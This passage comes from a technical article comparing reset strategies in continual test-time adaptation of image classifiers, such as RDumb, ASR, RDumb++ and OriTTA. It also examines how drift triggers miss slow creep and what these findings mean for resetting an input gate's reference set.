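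The reset interval made little difference between 500 and 2,000 batches. On separate test corruptions, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with a reset every 125 batches, 46.0 with 500, and between 46.4 and 46.7 with 1,000 to 2,000. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 batches, so RDumb spent most of each cycle near that level.

Later work has not found RDumb consistently better or worse than its rivals. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) proposed a method called PeTTA and found it better than RDumb at every reset frequency tested, even when the resets coincided with changes in the data, but its version of RDumb added the resets to a different base method, RoTTA. Sójka and colleagues ran the usual RDumb, which averaged 53.3 per cent to PeTTA's 46.6 with batches of 64 and matched PeTTA with batches of 10.

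#### Choosing when and what to reset

Lim and colleagues measured how RDumb's resets affected accuracy on the hardest CCC streams. About 40 per cent of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 percentage points on average, and the classifier then needed 214 batches to recover. ASR is meant to avoid this by resetting only when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and by restoring only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. A similar share of its resets lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

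They also compared several reset rules on the same base method, leaving out ASR's other components:

| When the classifier resets | Average accuracy on CCC |
|---|---|
| Never | 33.9% |
| When it becomes extremely confident | 31.7% |
| When the data shift far from the training data | 32.4% |
| On RDumb's fixed schedule | 34.5% |
| When predictions concentrate (ASR) | 37.3% |

Two of the three triggers did worse than never resetting, so a trigger isn't always better than a schedule. In the full method, ASR's trigger reached 38.3 per cent, while the best of four fixed intervals reached 35.9. Much of the benefit came from choosing which layers to reset. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 37.9 per cent, compared with 35.4 for resetting all of them.

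Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, also found that resetting the layers nearest the output worked best. Most alternatives, such as resetting random layers or those that had moved furthest, did worse than no reset. The reset raised their method's accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.3 on another. A frozen second model already guided the training, which may have left less for a reset to repair.

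Mishra's RDumb++, from January 2026, replaces RDumb's fixed reset schedule with two triggers. One reacts to unusual uncertainty in the classifier's predictions, the other to an unusual change in the predicted classes. On nine medium-difficulty CCC streams of a million images each, full resets averaged 44.2 per cent accuracy with the first trigger and 43.8 with the second, compared with 41.6 for RDumb. Soft resets, which move the weights only partway back, averaged 41.7 with either trigger. Mishra also reports 44.3 per cent for soft resets in a separate test, which is higher than any average in the main comparison, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The comparison includes only one fixed schedule, so RDumb might close some of the gap with a better interval.

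#### What carries over to a gate

These experiments show that returning a classifier's weights to a fixed state can stop errors from accumulating over millions of inputs, and that a poorly chosen trigger can do worse than a simple schedule. They don't measure how well resets limit wrong admissions, because the methods reset a classifier's weights rather than a gate's reference set, and nearly all the images belonged to classes the classifier knew.

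The reset intervals used on CCC don't carry over to a gate. The corruptions in CCC keep changing, so old adaptation soon loses much of its value, and the classifier relearns quickly after a reset. If a gate's ordinary data have shifted permanently, a reset discards adaptation that is still useful. A gate that consists of a centre and a radius also has no obvious equivalent of resetting the last layers.

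### How triggers miss slow creep

RDumb++ gained most where the data changed fastest. Its better trigger improved on RDumb by 5.7 percentage points on the fastest streams and by only 0.5 on the slowest, as its design would suggest. The trigger compares each measurement with a moving average of earlier ones and reacts when the difference exceeds $k$ standard deviations, so it misses slow drift for the same reason as a rolling reference window. If a measurement drifts by $g$ per batch and the average has a memory of $m$ batches, the average trails the measurement by only about $gm$.

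Suppose a trigger monitors the average of each batch of 64 inputs that the example gate admits, which has a standard deviation of about 0.125. Let $m$ be 100 and $k$ be 5, and let the average shift by 0.001 per batch. The gap settles at 0.1, less than one standard deviation. After 10,000 batches, the average has moved 10 units, more than three radii, but there is only about a one in eight chance that the trigger has fired. If the trigger compared each batch with the average at deployment, it would fire within about 625 batches.

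A more sensitive threshold can hide this weakness, because it causes false alarms and each accidental reset also removes creep. The trigger then acts partly as an irregular schedule. RDumb++ worked best with $k=2.5$, a threshold that a normally distributed measurement crosses by chance about once in 80 checks. Lim and colleagues found that lowering ASR's threshold improved accuracy, even though it caused more false alarms. Frequent false alarms do much more harm to a gate that takes thousands of inputs to relearn a legitimate change.

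ASR's baseline also moves. If predictions become concentrated because the data contain few classes, the baseline rises, which prevents needless resets. But it would also rise during a gradual collapse. Lim and colleagues tried several formulas for how fast the baseline should adjust. On the hardest streams, the chosen formula gave 21.4 per cent accuracy, while two others gave 4.1 and 0.3 per cent. Those two should make the baseline adjust faster on such streams, so the most likely explanation is that it rose along with the collapse and the resets came too late. Chen and colleagues' trigger has a similar weakness, because it compares the latest change in the weights with an anchor that their method regularly updates.

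OriTTA uses a fixed threshold instead of a moving baseline. It stores one image per class, reclassifies them all at intervals, and resets if more than a quarter are assigned to the same class. In 100 runs on foggy photographs it never collapsed, while some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of their runs. A fixed threshold can still miss smaller changes. The classifier could assign a fifth of the stored images to one wrong class without causing a reset. OriTTA also takes the stored images from the stream, after the classifier has accepted them.

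For a gate with a centre, the simplest trigger is the centre's distance from its original position. Resetting the example gate whenever its centre reaches 0.5 caps the displacement at one sixth of a radius. Ordinary fluctuations would almost never cause a reset, but legitimate drift would cause resets repeatedly. With the ordinary mean at 1.5, the centre would reach 0.5 about every 455 arrivals. After the second or third reset in a row, someone should label a random sample to find out whether the data have changed.

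Resets may also stop being enough. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) treats adaptation as temporary and uses sequential statistical tests that need no labels from the stream to detect when a model's performance has become unacceptable. The operator then takes the model offline and retrains it. For a gate, the equivalent is to suspend refitting and collect a new reference set.
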